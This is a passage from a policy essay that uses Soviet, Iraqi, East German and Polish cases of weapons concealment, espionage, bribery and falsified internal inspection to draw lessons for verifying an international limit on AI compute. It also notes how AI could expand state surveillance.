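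*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translations of papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the staff of the party's Central Committee. According to these papers, the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every previous Soviet statement, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the idea within a day.

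On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors formally protested against the Soviet biological weapons programme. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the party leadership, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memo with a selective history of the programme. When the Biopreparat official Kanatjan Alibekov brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the protest, a deputy minister told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

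Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter up to fifteen more times by July 1991, and Gorbachev kept denying it. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening him while he was losing control of the country. The first Western visitors reached Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived. Alibekov defected in 1992. That September Russia promised access to its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

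This is a discouraging precedent for a treaty on compute. The United States and Britain had a senior witness by the end of 1989, but they took more than two years to get an admission and never got full access. An AI agreement that specified how to detect a violation but not what would happen afterwards could easily leave its parties in the same position.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Unlike the Soviet germ programme, Iraq's nuclear programme was subject to inspection. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. But they were allowed to check only the material Iraq had declared. According to the IAEA, the four declared installations took up barely more than a quarter of the site.

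Iraqi scientists worked in the other buildings. After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, the government turned to enriching uranium, or raising the share of uranium-235, the kind used in bombs. Its main method was electromagnetic separation. A machine fires charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply, so a collector can catch them separately. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity. The United States had used it for its first atomic bombs and then given it up.

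The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes how this misled Western experts, who thought no country would choose such an outdated method and assumed satellites would spot such a large, power-hungry plant early on. The inspectors Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), call the oversight a major intelligence error. They estimate that the whole programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

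Iraq's main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had its own 175-megawatt electricity substation. That would be enough to power about 175,000 H100-equivalents, far above the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection of a data centre mostly feasible. Even so, during the 1991 Gulf War American analysts listed Tarmiya as a possible missile factory or a plant for a different enrichment method. They learned how important it was only by luck, when an American pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment.

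The purchases did not reveal Tarmiya either. Iraq's state electricity company ordered the huge iron cores for the magnets unfinished from European foundries, and Iraqi factories did the precise machining. Most of the other parts were ordinary laboratory goods that no export rule covered.

### Trucks in the desert

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In theory, inspectors could now go anywhere. While the first team was in the country in May 1991, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled abroad and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic project. His account helped inspectors make sense of Tarmiya and an identical plant further north.

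Iraqi staff were meanwhile burying the magnets, digging them up and driving them around. Inspectors had been giving at least six hours' notice of each visit. On 23 June guards kept them out of a military base where they could see crates through the fence, and the base was empty when they got in three days later. On 28 June they arrived without notice at another compound, near Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let a few of them climb a water tower, and from there they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Inspectors drove round the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq admitted to its enrichment programmes soon afterwards.

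The secret had lasted about nine years. Davis and Kay calculate that Tarmiya, once finished, could have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year. When the war began, only eight of its planned 70 separators were running, and they had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched far too little for a weapon.

The IAEA later argued that wider powers would have prevented most of the hidden work at Tuwaitha. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. But the IAEA's argument concerned undeclared buildings at a site its inspectors already visited. Tarmiya was a separate site, and inspectors would have needed a reason to go there.

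The IAEA also had the power to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but it had never used that power in Iraq, and no government had urged it to. Kelley, who inspected Iraq himself, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has made only two minor attempts at special inspections in about 50 years, because demanding one can cause a diplomatic crisis. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), find that formal challenges tend to go unused when the violator is backed by a great power. They suggest that unusual patterns in compute data should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove one political obstacle, but governments would still have to agree on the triggers, and a country that expected to break the rules would want the thresholds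 set high.

### Why Iraq could not prove it had disarmed

By the end of 1991 Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons, but it could not convince other governments that it had. In 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) attributes Iraq's failure to convince them largely to a problem Iraq had created for itself. Under the Security Council's terms, economic sanctions could end only if Iraq disclosed everything. But every new admission proved that Iraq had lied before, which made other governments less willing to lift the sanctions.

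In a 2023 talk, Braut-Hegghammer described how Iraq's concealment began. In spring 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists advised full disclosure because they didn't think they could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, overruled them and ordered them to declare only what foreign governments already knew. After the truck convoy exposed that plan, Iraq still had undeclared chemical and biological weapons. Handing them over would have revealed another lie, so officials destroyed them in secret.

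The inspectors were trying to match every weapon and every ton of material that Iraq had made with proof of what had happened to it. Iraq had blown up, burned or buried the evidence, along with many of the records, so the inspectors could not check even an honest account.

Kamil defected to Jordan in August 1995. A few weeks earlier, Iraq had admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Iraqi officials did not know what Kamil would say, so they gathered boxes of hidden documents, locked them in a henhouse on his farm and hinted to inspectors that they should look there. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) quotes a 2004 CIA review that recognised this as a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, Western governments took it as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

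Before the 2003 invasion, some Iraqi officials ignored orders to cooperate with the weapons inspectors, and ministers spent hours pleading with these officials to obey. Some scientists had hidden designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them later. According to Braut-Hegghammer, some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe his assurance that Iraq had no forbidden weapons.

Pauly thinks this account blames Iraq too much. Iraq's leaders had an incentive to comply fully only if they believed that doing so would end the sanctions, and the United States gave them good reason to doubt that. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that she disagreed with governments that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam's recorded conversations support Pauly on this point, since he was already complaining in August 1991 that he had received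 nothing for his concessions. But by then Iraq had chosen to declare as little as possible, so mistrust of the United States can better explain why the deception lasted than why it began.

South Africa had the same gap in its evidence. It secretly built seven nuclear devices, dismantled them by 1991 and destroyed most of the records before disclosing the programme in 1993. Kelley, who also worked on that case, says a few people resolved it through cooperative visits. South Africa had invited the inspectors, and other governments wanted to believe its account.

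An AI agreement could produce the same trap. Suppose a government trained a forbidden model, regretted it and deleted the files. It could show inspectors an empty disk, but it could not prove that no copy remained, because models are easy to copy. Inspectors would need access to the training logs and the staff even to find out what the government had made. Requiring states to keep such records and reducing penalties for those that confess early would help, but only if the other parties then kept their promises.

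### Buying and stealing computers

The third case is closer to today's export controls on chips. From 1950 the United States and its allies used a committee in Paris known as CoCom to coordinate their restrictions on selling strategic goods, including advanced computers and chipmaking equipment, to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union and East Germany had never agreed to respect this embargo, and they evaded it by buying through middlemen, copying Western machines and spying.

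Copying foreign designs kept the Soviet bloc supplied with computers but left it technologically behind. Its main family of large computers imitated IBM's System/360. IBM had announced that system in 1964, and the first copies appeared only in the early 1970s. In September 1988, engineers presented the East German leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese firms were already mass-producing chips of that capacity, which East Germany never managed to do.

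A leak from inside the KGB exposed the Soviet side of this effort. Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the department that collected Western technology, began passing documents to French intelligence in 1981 under the codename "Farewell". He handed over thousands, including lists of what Soviet industry wanted and what the KGB had already obtained. France shared them with the United States and expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983. The Soviet authorities later executed Vetrov. Western governments had already known in general terms that the Soviet Union was stealing technology, but the leak came some 31 years after the embargo began.

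East Germany's effort is easier to measure. Its foreign espionage branch destroyed most of its files in 1990, but a database that catalogued its incoming information survived. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* counts 189,725 items received between 1970 and 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) matches this flow of information to the total factor productivity of different industries, which is their output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. It estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio was 50%, for example, it would otherwise have been about 43%.

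A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank that summarised an earlier version of the study, reports a 41% gain in electronics, against about 10% for the whole economy. It also puts the return on the €11 million programme at more than 500 to 1. That is probably too high, because €11 million spread over 189,725 items is about €58 each, which can hardly have covered the salaries of the officers who handled them.

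Even with this help, West German productivity was 3.6 times as high as East Germany's. It is unknown how much of the gap came from the embargo, because central planning also held East German industry back. Espionage supplied designs and methods, but East Germany still had to manufacture the chips. Similarly, a country under a chip embargo today could quickly steal an algorithm or a finished model but still be unable to make the chips it needs to train the next one.

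### Do surveillance states hide large projects better?

A government that already monitors its population can also monitor the scientists who might expose it, so it seems a surveillance state could cheat on a compute treaty more safely than an open society could.

| Programme | What exposed it | Time until exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector, after an accident had raised suspicion | 14 years from the treaty's entry into force (4 to the accident) |
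| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Wartime bombing, a defector and surprise inspections | About 9 years |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Inspectors' evidence, then a defector | More than 4 years after inspections began |
| Soviet collection of embargoed technology | A KGB officer's leak | About 31 years from the start of the embargo |

Thousands of people worked on Soviet germ weapons, and none of them gave the West a full account before Pasechnik. Every Biopreparat scientist who talked publicly did so after defecting or after the Soviet Union collapsed. Zilinskas adds that the officers who ran the military side have never talked, except to deny that the programme existed or that it was offensive.

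Far more information got out of the American biological programme than out of the Soviet one. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme during the Second World War, published two books that Soviet scientists found useful. The Pentagon later released designs for small germ bombs, which Soviet engineers apparently copied. But the United States was not breaking any treaty at the time and had less reason to hide the work, so the contrast exaggerates the difference between the two systems.

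Less closely watched societies have also kept big secrets. South Africa had a harsh security police but nothing like the Stasi's network of informers, and the world learned the details of its bombs only when its president announced them. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people without Germany or the American public finding out, though the Soviet Union learned of it through spies inside the project. The table also leaves out programmes that were never discovered, so if surveillance states hide things better, their best-hidden projects are missing from it.

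Whether a government could hide a programme depended at least as much on the technology as on the kind of state. The KGB guarded both missile and biological weapons programmes, yet American satellites could count missile silos. Under a treaty signed in 1987, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, checking what left the gate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains the contrast using work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places large AI clusters between the two, because outsiders can see the buildings and their power supply but not whether the chips inside are doing permitted or forbidden work.

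A secret police force is therefore most useful for hiding a site's purpose. It cannot hide the site from a satellite, and Iraq concealed Tarmiya only because foreign analysts misread what they saw. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model could do it in a known data centre, tell most of the staff that they were working on something else and rely on the police to keep the rest quiet. Inspectors who depended on whistleblowers would be least effective there and would need evidence from the chips themselves.

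Whistleblowers were also slow. Pasechnik, Alibekov, Kamil and the Iraqi engineer talked only once they were abroad, and Vetrov, who stayed in Moscow, was executed for it. A verifying body could encourage people to come forward sooner by offering asylum to staff and their families, and by requiring every party to publish the treaty's rules to everyone who works with the chips. Even then, a defector would probably come too late to stop a training run, since the quickest exposure in the table took more than four years.

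## Why did the watchers' own people fail them?

Vetrov, the officer who exposed the Soviet effort to steal Western technology, was one of many employees of surveillance states who worked against their employers. Some fled with secrets, and others sold favours. Many more exaggerated their work in their reports, and some were weak candidates from the start. A limit on AI compute would also depend on people with special access, so it matters how these failures happened and which precautions helped.

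### Officers who left with secrets

Werner Stiller, a physicist, was a first lieutenant in the Stasi's foreign espionage branch, where he ran agents who collected Western science and technology. By 1978 he was also in secret contact with West German intelligence. In January 1979 he took papers from his department and used official documents to get past the guards at Friedrichstraße station and cross to West Berlin. West German police arrested more than a dozen East German agents, and others escaped to the East.

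Stiller's colleagues knew what they risked if they followed him. Werner Teske, a captain in the same branch, had taken secret papers home while he considered defecting. He never left, but a military court sentenced him to death, and the state executed him in June 1981.

From 1972, the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin supervised the move of the foreign intelligence archive to a new headquarters outside Moscow, which required him to check hundreds of thousands of files. He took notes from them for about twelve years, carried the notes out in his clothes and hid them at his country house. Guards sometimes searched bags but not people. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he took samples to a British embassy in the Baltic states, and Britain brought him, his family and his notes out of Russia.

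Secret services try to limit such losses by telling each officer only what he needs to know. That rule couldn't protect the KGB from Mitrokhin, because he was moving its whole archive. An inspectorate that kept every AI developer's training logs in one database would have staff with similarly broad access.

Because East German commanders expected border guards to flee, they sent them out in pairs and kept changing the pairs so that two men who trusted each other would rarely patrol together. About 2,500 guards still fled between 1961 and 1989, by a commonly cited count. Border troops made up roughly 0.3% of the population at any one time, but guards accounted for about 6% of escapes through the fortifications. The comparison exaggerates their advantage, because conscript turnover meant that many more men served over those years than at any one time.

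Other insiders leaked papers and stayed in their jobs. In 1983 Polish intelligence learned that the underground opposition in Gdańsk had secret papers about the unrest of December 1970, when troops shot striking workers. Zieliński (2013), in *Materiały kontroli resortowych jako przedmiot badań historyka*, a study of the Polish interior ministry's internal inspections, describes the search for the source. Twelve officers in the local archive alone had seen the material, and officials had sent parts of it elsewhere after a telephone call, without listing who read it. The inspectors gave up. Zieliński thinks leaks were fairly rare and mostly went to party officials fighting local rivals, but inspectors who couldn't trace a leak they knew about were poorly placed to count the others.

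### What bribes did to the policing of forbidden trade

Soviet citizens bribed officials for help with housing, work and food, and bribed police, prosecutors and judges for help with the law. The historian James Heinzen documented this for Stalin's last decade from the archives of the courts, the prosecutors, the interior ministry and the Communist Party. According to Osokina's (2018) review of his book *The Art of the Bribe*, Heinzen explains that bribery was often a rational response to shortages and harsh, unjust punishments, and that many people were reluctant to report it. The state's campaigns against bribery had little effect because the state maintained the shortages that caused it.

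Osokina thinks Heinzen's book understates how common the same practices already were in the 1930s, when people paid bribes for passports and other things. The Soviet state used internal passports to control where people lived, so a bribe could help someone evade one of its main ways of tracking people. In an earlier article, Heinzen describes a "market" for bribes in which intermediaries played an important part. They presumably made bribery safer, because an official didn't have to deal with a stranger who might be setting a trap.

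The best example of what this did to enforcement comes from clothing factories in Frunze (now Bishkek), the capital of Soviet Kyrgyzstan. Heinzen (2020), in *Soviet Entrepreneurs in the Late Socialist Shadow Economy*, reconstructs a large illegal business there in the 1950s and early 1960s. The authorities put more than 80 people on trial in three main cases. In two of the trials, the defendants were mainly police, prosecutors and judges, and the courts passed seven death sentences. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had introduced the death penalty for the worst cases of bribery and theft of state property in 1961–62. Heinzen argues that the scale of such businesses helps explain why Khrushchev introduced it.

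The press never mentioned the two trials of law enforcement officials. Soviet newspapers nearly always omitted the names of convicted police and senior party members to protect public trust. So a former defence lawyer who later counted the names in press coverage of death penalty cases got a distorted picture of who had committed these crimes.

Arrest figures for a forbidden trade mean little if the police are protecting part of it. Officers who take a trader's bribes don't report him, but they can still arrest his competitors and appear to be enforcing the ban. Protected businesses could also grow large. Between 1948 and 1952, under Stalin, a man named Pavlenko ran a sprawling private construction company even though the Soviet Union banned private companies.

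A limit on AI chips would create a similar market, because chips would be worth more to people who could not buy them legally. At the 2025 price of about $30,000 each, 1,000 smuggled H100s would cost $30 million. A $1 million bribe would add only about 3% to that cost, and it would tempt most inspectors.

Illegal shoemakers in Soviet Ukraine and Georgia exploited the official norms for leather use. Their new machines needed less leather than the norms allowed, which left them with spare material. AI developers could do the same with computing power. If an inspector's estimate of what a declared job requires is out of date, a company with better software could finish the job early and use the remaining chip-hours for something else.

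### Reports that made the work look good

The Polish interior ministry left unusually good evidence of false reporting because it kept inspecting its own offices. From 1984 its rules required it to inspect every unit at least once every five years. Several dozen inspectors would visit a provincial office, split up among its divisions and examine a sample of the files on informers and cases.

Local offices often ignored orders from Warsaw. Officers needed approval from the province's deputy chief for security before using compromising evidence to recruit an informer. In one division in Lublin, a more junior official had approved five of nine such recruitments. In Kielce, the counter-intelligence division had not registered a person it suspected of contact with American intelligence, and its head kept the papers in his own cupboard. In Ciechanów, the counter-intelligence division missed every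 recruitment target for 18 months while its number of informers fell from 134 to 107.

Officers improved their figures in several ways. One was to keep useless informers on the books. In one division in Bielsko-Biała, 133 of 248 informers (54%) were what the ministry called "statistical", meaning they supplied almost nothing of value. Another was to include recruits from offices the inspectors had not examined. The provincial chief in Płock told the minister that his service had recruited 180 informers since its inspection, but only an appendix showed that this included the district offices. The divisions the inspectors had examined had recruited 97.

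The ministry judged officers partly by whether they met each informer about once a month. In 1987, 18 officers in one division in Piła held 1,659 meetings with 144 informers, an average of 0.96 a month:

1,659 ÷ (144 × 12) ≈ 0.96

The inspection report gave the average as 1.24. It overstated the rates of 13 of the 18 officers and understated none by more than a rounding error. Zieliński can't tell whether this was fraud or bad arithmetic, but honest mistakes would probably have gone both ways.

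Inventing an informer outright was apparently much rarer. In December 1988 Captain Andrzej Stępień of Kielce registered a man as the informer "Eugeniusz" two days before the conversation in which he was supposed to recruit him. He never mentioned cooperation in that conversation, but wrote a false account of how they had agreed to stay in touch. The date suggests he wanted one more recruit for the annual statistics. Inspectors spotted the lie, but his superiors only gave him a warning talk and did not cut his special allowance. Zieliński knows of no other case like it from the 1980s. He says a historian who had only the informer's file could not have guessed that the account was false.

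Officers faked expenses more often. In Radom, inspectors found 28 false reports of gifts to informers, which officers wrote to cover their commander's spending, and suspected there were more. A man who read his own file in 1992 kept calm until he reached an officer's claim for a restaurant meal, then burst out that he had paid for it himself. Zieliński stresses that a faked payment doesn't mean the officer invented the informer.

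### Who wanted the job

A secret police force can also fail because of the people it attracts. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel studied Intelligence Battalion 601, which organised the kidnapping and killing of thousands of people under Argentina's last dictatorship. Its officers came from the army, so the researchers could compare those who joined with those who did not. They collected the records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, 152 of whom had served in the battalion.

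They ranked each officer within his graduating class, from 0 for the top to 100 for the bottom, and used a regression to estimate how rank affected the chance of joining. They adjusted for other influences, including the officer's branch of the army and how much of his training had taken place under military rule. An average infantry officer at the top of his class had a 2.5% chance of joining, and one at the bottom had a 9% chance, 3.6 times as high. Both estimates have considerable uncertainty (2–4% and 5–14%), but the ranges don't overlap. If the chance rose steadily from the top of the class to the bottom, about two-thirds of the battalion's officers came from the bottom half of their class.

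Scharpf and Gläßel attribute this to career pressure. The Argentine army forced out officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and those with poor marks rarely got the advanced training that led to promotion. Secret police work was unpleasant, so officers with better prospects avoided it. Weaker officers could use it to prove their loyalty, and the army rewarded them. Members of the secret police battalion stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer than similar officers who never joined it. Dictators may also prefer agents with few other career options, since able ones could plot against them.

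The study is good evidence about who joined, but it doesn't measure how well they did the work. Marks at a military academy are a poor guide to skill at intelligence work, and the battalion was horribly effective at making people disappear. Argentina was also a military regime with a promotion system that many countries lack. Scharpf thinks the same career logic applies even in companies, according to the University of Copenhagen's (2026) announcement of the two researchers' book on the subject.

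An AI inspectorate would probably have its own recruitment problem. AI companies can pay engineers far more than an international agency could, so many of the people best able to recognise a hidden training run would work for the companies. Inspectors who hoped to work for those companies later would have a reason not to antagonise them.

### Who checks the checkers?

A ministry that distrusts its officers can send inspectors, but then it has to trust the inspectors. Political scientists call this the guardian problem, after the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. It is worse in a dictatorship because the guards can also turn on the ruler.

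Stalin dealt with the threat from his secret police chiefs by having two of them killed. *Watching the Watchers*, Thomson's study of communist secret police forces, describes how Stalin removed Genrikh Yagoda as head of the NKVD, the KGB's predecessor, in 1936 and later had him executed. Yagoda's successor, Nikolai Yezhov, purged Yagoda's officers and ran the mass arrests and killings of the Great Terror. In 1938 Stalin replaced Yezhov with his deputy, Lavrentii Beria, who had been undermining him. Yezhov was also shot. These purges kept any police chief from becoming Stalin's rival, but they must have taught the survivors that reporting too few enemies was dangerous.

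Dictators can also set rival agencies to watch each other. The Soviet Union had two security ministries side by side for about ten years from 1943. But Thomson finds that each of the six communist governments in Central and Eastern Europe relied mainly on a single agency for repression, foreign espionage and catching spies. Party leaders therefore had few independent ways to check what that agency told them. They did not fully trust their armies, and Soviet troops put down the uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. By 1989 the Soviet leadership was no longer willing to rescue them.

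The remaining method was control by the party and the ministry, as in Poland, and its weaknesses were mundane. The rules required inspectors to warn an office before they came, and offices used the time to prepare. The Kielce office struck 68 informers off its books in the three months before its 1985 inspection, compared with 53 in all of the previous year. In Opole, the hosts put on a sale of scarce consumer goods at the holiday centre where most of the inspectors were staying. In Chełm, parents complained that a visiting inspector had harassed two young women in a restaurant, and the local official whose work he was inspecting asked them to withdraw the complaint. That would have made it hard for the inspector to write a harsh report about the official.

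Inspectors could also make an office look better than it was through their choice of files. In one division in Krosno, they examined 43 of its 95 informers and called the sample representative, though it included all eight of the most active ones. Other inspectors didn't know what to look for. In Siedlce, one approved a register that listed informers' real names, a serious breach of secrecy rules, probably because he normally worked with archive registers, which were allowed to include names.

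The worst failure was in Radom, where the commander, Colonel Marian Mozgawa, made his officers fake expenses and denied promotion to those who refused. The head of the local inspection division reported irregularities in 1976 and 1979, but Mozgawa ordered him to rewrite both reports to leave only trivial faults. Mozgawa then became a director general at the ministry. In 1981 a commission finally told the minister that Mozgawa had broken the rules. It excused him partly because of his good results but recommended getting him out of the ministry quickly.

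Control from above worked better when someone outside the chain of command could press a complaint. The accusations against Mozgawa came up at a party meeting in Radom in May 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was legal and officials could criticise one another more freely. Something similar happened in Nowy Sącz that year. Inspectors first looked into anonymous complaints and suggested little more than replacing the head of the traffic police. They reopened the matter after the local party organisation took it up and a party newspaper printed the charges.

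The Radom case also shows that a second checker helps only if whatever gets a cheat past the first check doesn't also get him past the second, as with the barriers on East Germany's border. The local inspectors in Radom answered to the man they were inspecting, so adding more of them would have made little difference. No communist ministry could give its own staff a strong reason to catch each other's cheating. MIRI's draft treaty would give American and Chinese inspectors such a reason by requiring both sides to approve a training run.

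Zieliński trusts the criticisms in Polish inspection reports more than the praise. The head of each inspected division had to sign the report and could object to it, so he is unlikely to have accepted a false accusation. A historian can learn almost nothing from general approval, such as a remark that the paperwork was in order. AI inspectors could adopt the signature rule, and governments should be similarly wary of inspection reports that find no problems.

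### Where the temptation would be in a compute-monitoring system

Four groups of people would hold posts with similar temptations.

Inspectors would know which sites they were going to visit and when. Someone who sold that information could give a developer time to move chips or wipe logs, even if every inspection was thorough. Using mixed teams and choosing sites late would make the information harder to sell.

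Auditors would choose which jobs to examine and judge what each project was for. If the company paid them and could replace them, they would have the same reason to be lenient as the inspectors who enjoyed a provincial office's hospitality. A body outside the company could instead pay them and choose the jobs at random.

**Chip makers' staff** could leave chips off a register or report them as scrap. Some would also handle the secret keys that chips use to sign records of their own work. Someone with a stolen key could forge these records, possibly for many chips at once, so a single employee could do damage on Mitrokhin's scale. Manufacturers could give each chip its own key and prevent anyone from copying the whole set.

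Data-centre technicians would be closest to the machines. They could route a cable round a monitoring device, replace a meter or bring in unregistered chips during a repair, often at night with few people about. East Germany kept changing which guards were paired together. This is a reasonable model for technicians, preferably with one member of each pair working for the verifier. Technicians would also be among the first to notice an undeclared hall of chips, so a verifier would have to guard against them while also relying on them as witnesses.

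## How much of the collected information was understood, and would AI change that?

Secret police forces collected far more than even honest, capable staff had time to read. Some of what they understood had no effect on their governments' actions.

### Letters, calls and kilometres of files

In 1989 the Stasi's mail department had just over 500 employees in Berlin and about three times as many in the regions. According to Stasi-Mediathek, staff in postal uniforms worked in secret rooms at East Germany's 15 letter-sorting offices and filtered all the mail. They picked out letters by appearance, handwriting or address and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used machines to open and reseal the letters.

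Estimates of how many letters the Stasi read vary. A thesis written at the Stasi's own college claimed that in the 1970s one employee could sort 4,000 to 6,000 items per shift and another could read about 800 a day. In an eight-hour day, the reader would have 36 seconds to decipher each letter and check it against an ever longer list of criteria. In an essay in the collection *Staatssicherheit*, available from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, Arno Polzin doubts that anyone could keep this up. He adds that the machines in Leipzig could process up to 1,000 letters per shift, but that the Stasi didn't have enough people to run such machines everywhere and assess the contents.

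The Stasi could also tap more telephone conversation than its staff could listen to. In the late 1980s it could tap at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, and the department responsible had just over 1,000 employees. One hour at full capacity would have produced 4,000 hours of conversation, which would have taken the whole department half a working day to hear.

Only about 51 of the 111 kilometres of surviving Stasi files come from the agency's own archives, according to the DDR Museum's *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*. The other 60 kilometres came unsorted from employees' offices in 1990. An officer could use a report in his own cupboard, but colleagues elsewhere would have had trouble finding it unless he had told them about it or entered it in a shared index.

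The Soviet secret police had too few people to read mail as well. *Salajane kontroll* (Saueauk, 2014), a study of Soviet mail interception, reports that the mail unit in Estonia had filled only 10 of its 30 posts when war broke out there in 1941. In 1946 the Communist Party ordered that 100 young women be recruited for this work, and 60 started.

For years the KGB tried to check all foreign mail, even testing it for invisible ink. In 1968 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, issued an instruction replacing these full checks with selective ones. Technical capacity limited how much mail the KGB could check.

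The KGB still kept a card for everyone who wrote abroad. In Lithuania it had 381,000 such people on file at the start of 1964, about 13% of the population, and 525,000 by 1972, about 17%. Clerks noted the type of correspondence, such as relatives, love affairs, chess, stamp collecting or Esperanto. Officers consulted these notes when someone applied to travel. But Saueauk doubts that letters revealed much of importance to state security by then, because both Soviet citizens and émigrés knew the KGB opened them.

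### Accurate reports that changed little

The East German leadership blamed the Stasi for failing to warn it of the uprising of June 1953 and demanded regular reports. But in 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that reports on the public mood damaged the party and gave enemy propaganda a legal outlet. The Stasi stopped its regular bulletin at the end of that year and sharply cut back its reporting on opinion. Its new minister, Erich Mielke, made such reporting a core task again in 1960.

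Over the following decades, the Stasi reported to a small group of leaders on shortages, industrial failures, escapes, applications to leave the country and opposition groups. Recipients had to return each report after reading it. On 13 November 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened, Mielke told parliament that the Stasi had drawn attention to many problems but that the leadership had not always taken its reports into account. Münkel writes that Mielke was astonished that the party leader, Erich Honecker, and his colleagues had apparently ignored most of them.

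Mielke had an obvious motive to blame others, but the Stasi's figures support him on at least one point. Its total for 1988 included the thousands of people who had not returned from approved trips, while the defence minister's 93% success rate left them out. The leadership could have learned from the Stasi that people were leaving. Keeping them would have required political changes that Honecker did not want to make, and more reports were unlikely to persuade him.

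The Stasi's reports were better at explaining why people were unhappy than at predicting when they would act. As in Lithuania, people had learned to hide their disloyalty, so even a reader who understood everything in the files might have been surprised by how fast the protests grew.

### A total that nobody could add up

The Soviet leadership had a different problem, because some of the information it needed did not exist in one place. In 1980 the official defence budget was 17.1 billion rubles, which according to the Hoover Institution was less than people spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compares the official figure with other estimates for the same year.

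| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of national income (GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Soviet budget as restated in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% |

Officials had produced the low figure by moving weapons and military research costs into the budget for the civilian economy, in order to influence arms negotiations. Stalin's government had falsified its defence budget for the same reason in the early 1930s, but it had kept a second, accurate set of accounts for the Politburo, the party's top committee.

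Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, secrecy rules kept most Politburo members from seeing the defence budget. In *Secret Leviathan*, Harrison argues that by the last Soviet years even the top leaders did not know how much the country was spending on defence. Nobody had a right to information beyond their own area of responsibility, and as a result the leadership lost control over military spending.

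Outsiders could not easily work out total Soviet defence spending afterwards. In 1990–91 the economist Dmitri Steinberg asked statisticians and former defence managers in Moscow about hidden costs. His upper limit for 1989 was 133 billion rubles, compared with an official figure of about 77 billion. Harrison has a document dated January 1981 with figures much higher than any of the estimates for 1980, but he can't be sure it is genuine.

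A government could lose track of its compute in the same way. Its army, intelligence agencies, universities and state companies might each own chips, rent more from private firms, and have reasons to hide what they were doing. AI companies also keep some projects secret from most of their own staff, partly to protect the work from rivals and spies. If two companies share a cluster for joint research, both might count it, or neither.

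A state or company could therefore send inspectors a wrong declaration without meaning to. The inspectors would find chips missing from it and might suspect cheating, as inspectors did in Iraq when officials could not account for old weapons. To avoid this, one office in each country or company would need the right to see every project's chip-hours. The office wouldn't need to know what the projects were for, so an employee who leaked its records would do less damage than Mitrokhin, the KGB archivist who copied secrets from a whole archive. Inspectors could then compare the office's total with their own count of chips at each site.

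### What AI adds to surveillance

AI removes much of the limit on how much collected material a state can read. Current models can read and translate a handwritten letter in seconds and compare it with thousands of others. They can also transcribe phone calls, so monitoring the Stasi's 4,000 lines would no longer require thousands of listeners.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer in the CIA's journal, argues that AI's main effect is on the analysis of records that security services already collect. Finding signs of spying in masses of innocent data used to take too much labour. Now software can follow a suspected spy across many cameras, detect when he brushes past someone and identify that person by their face.

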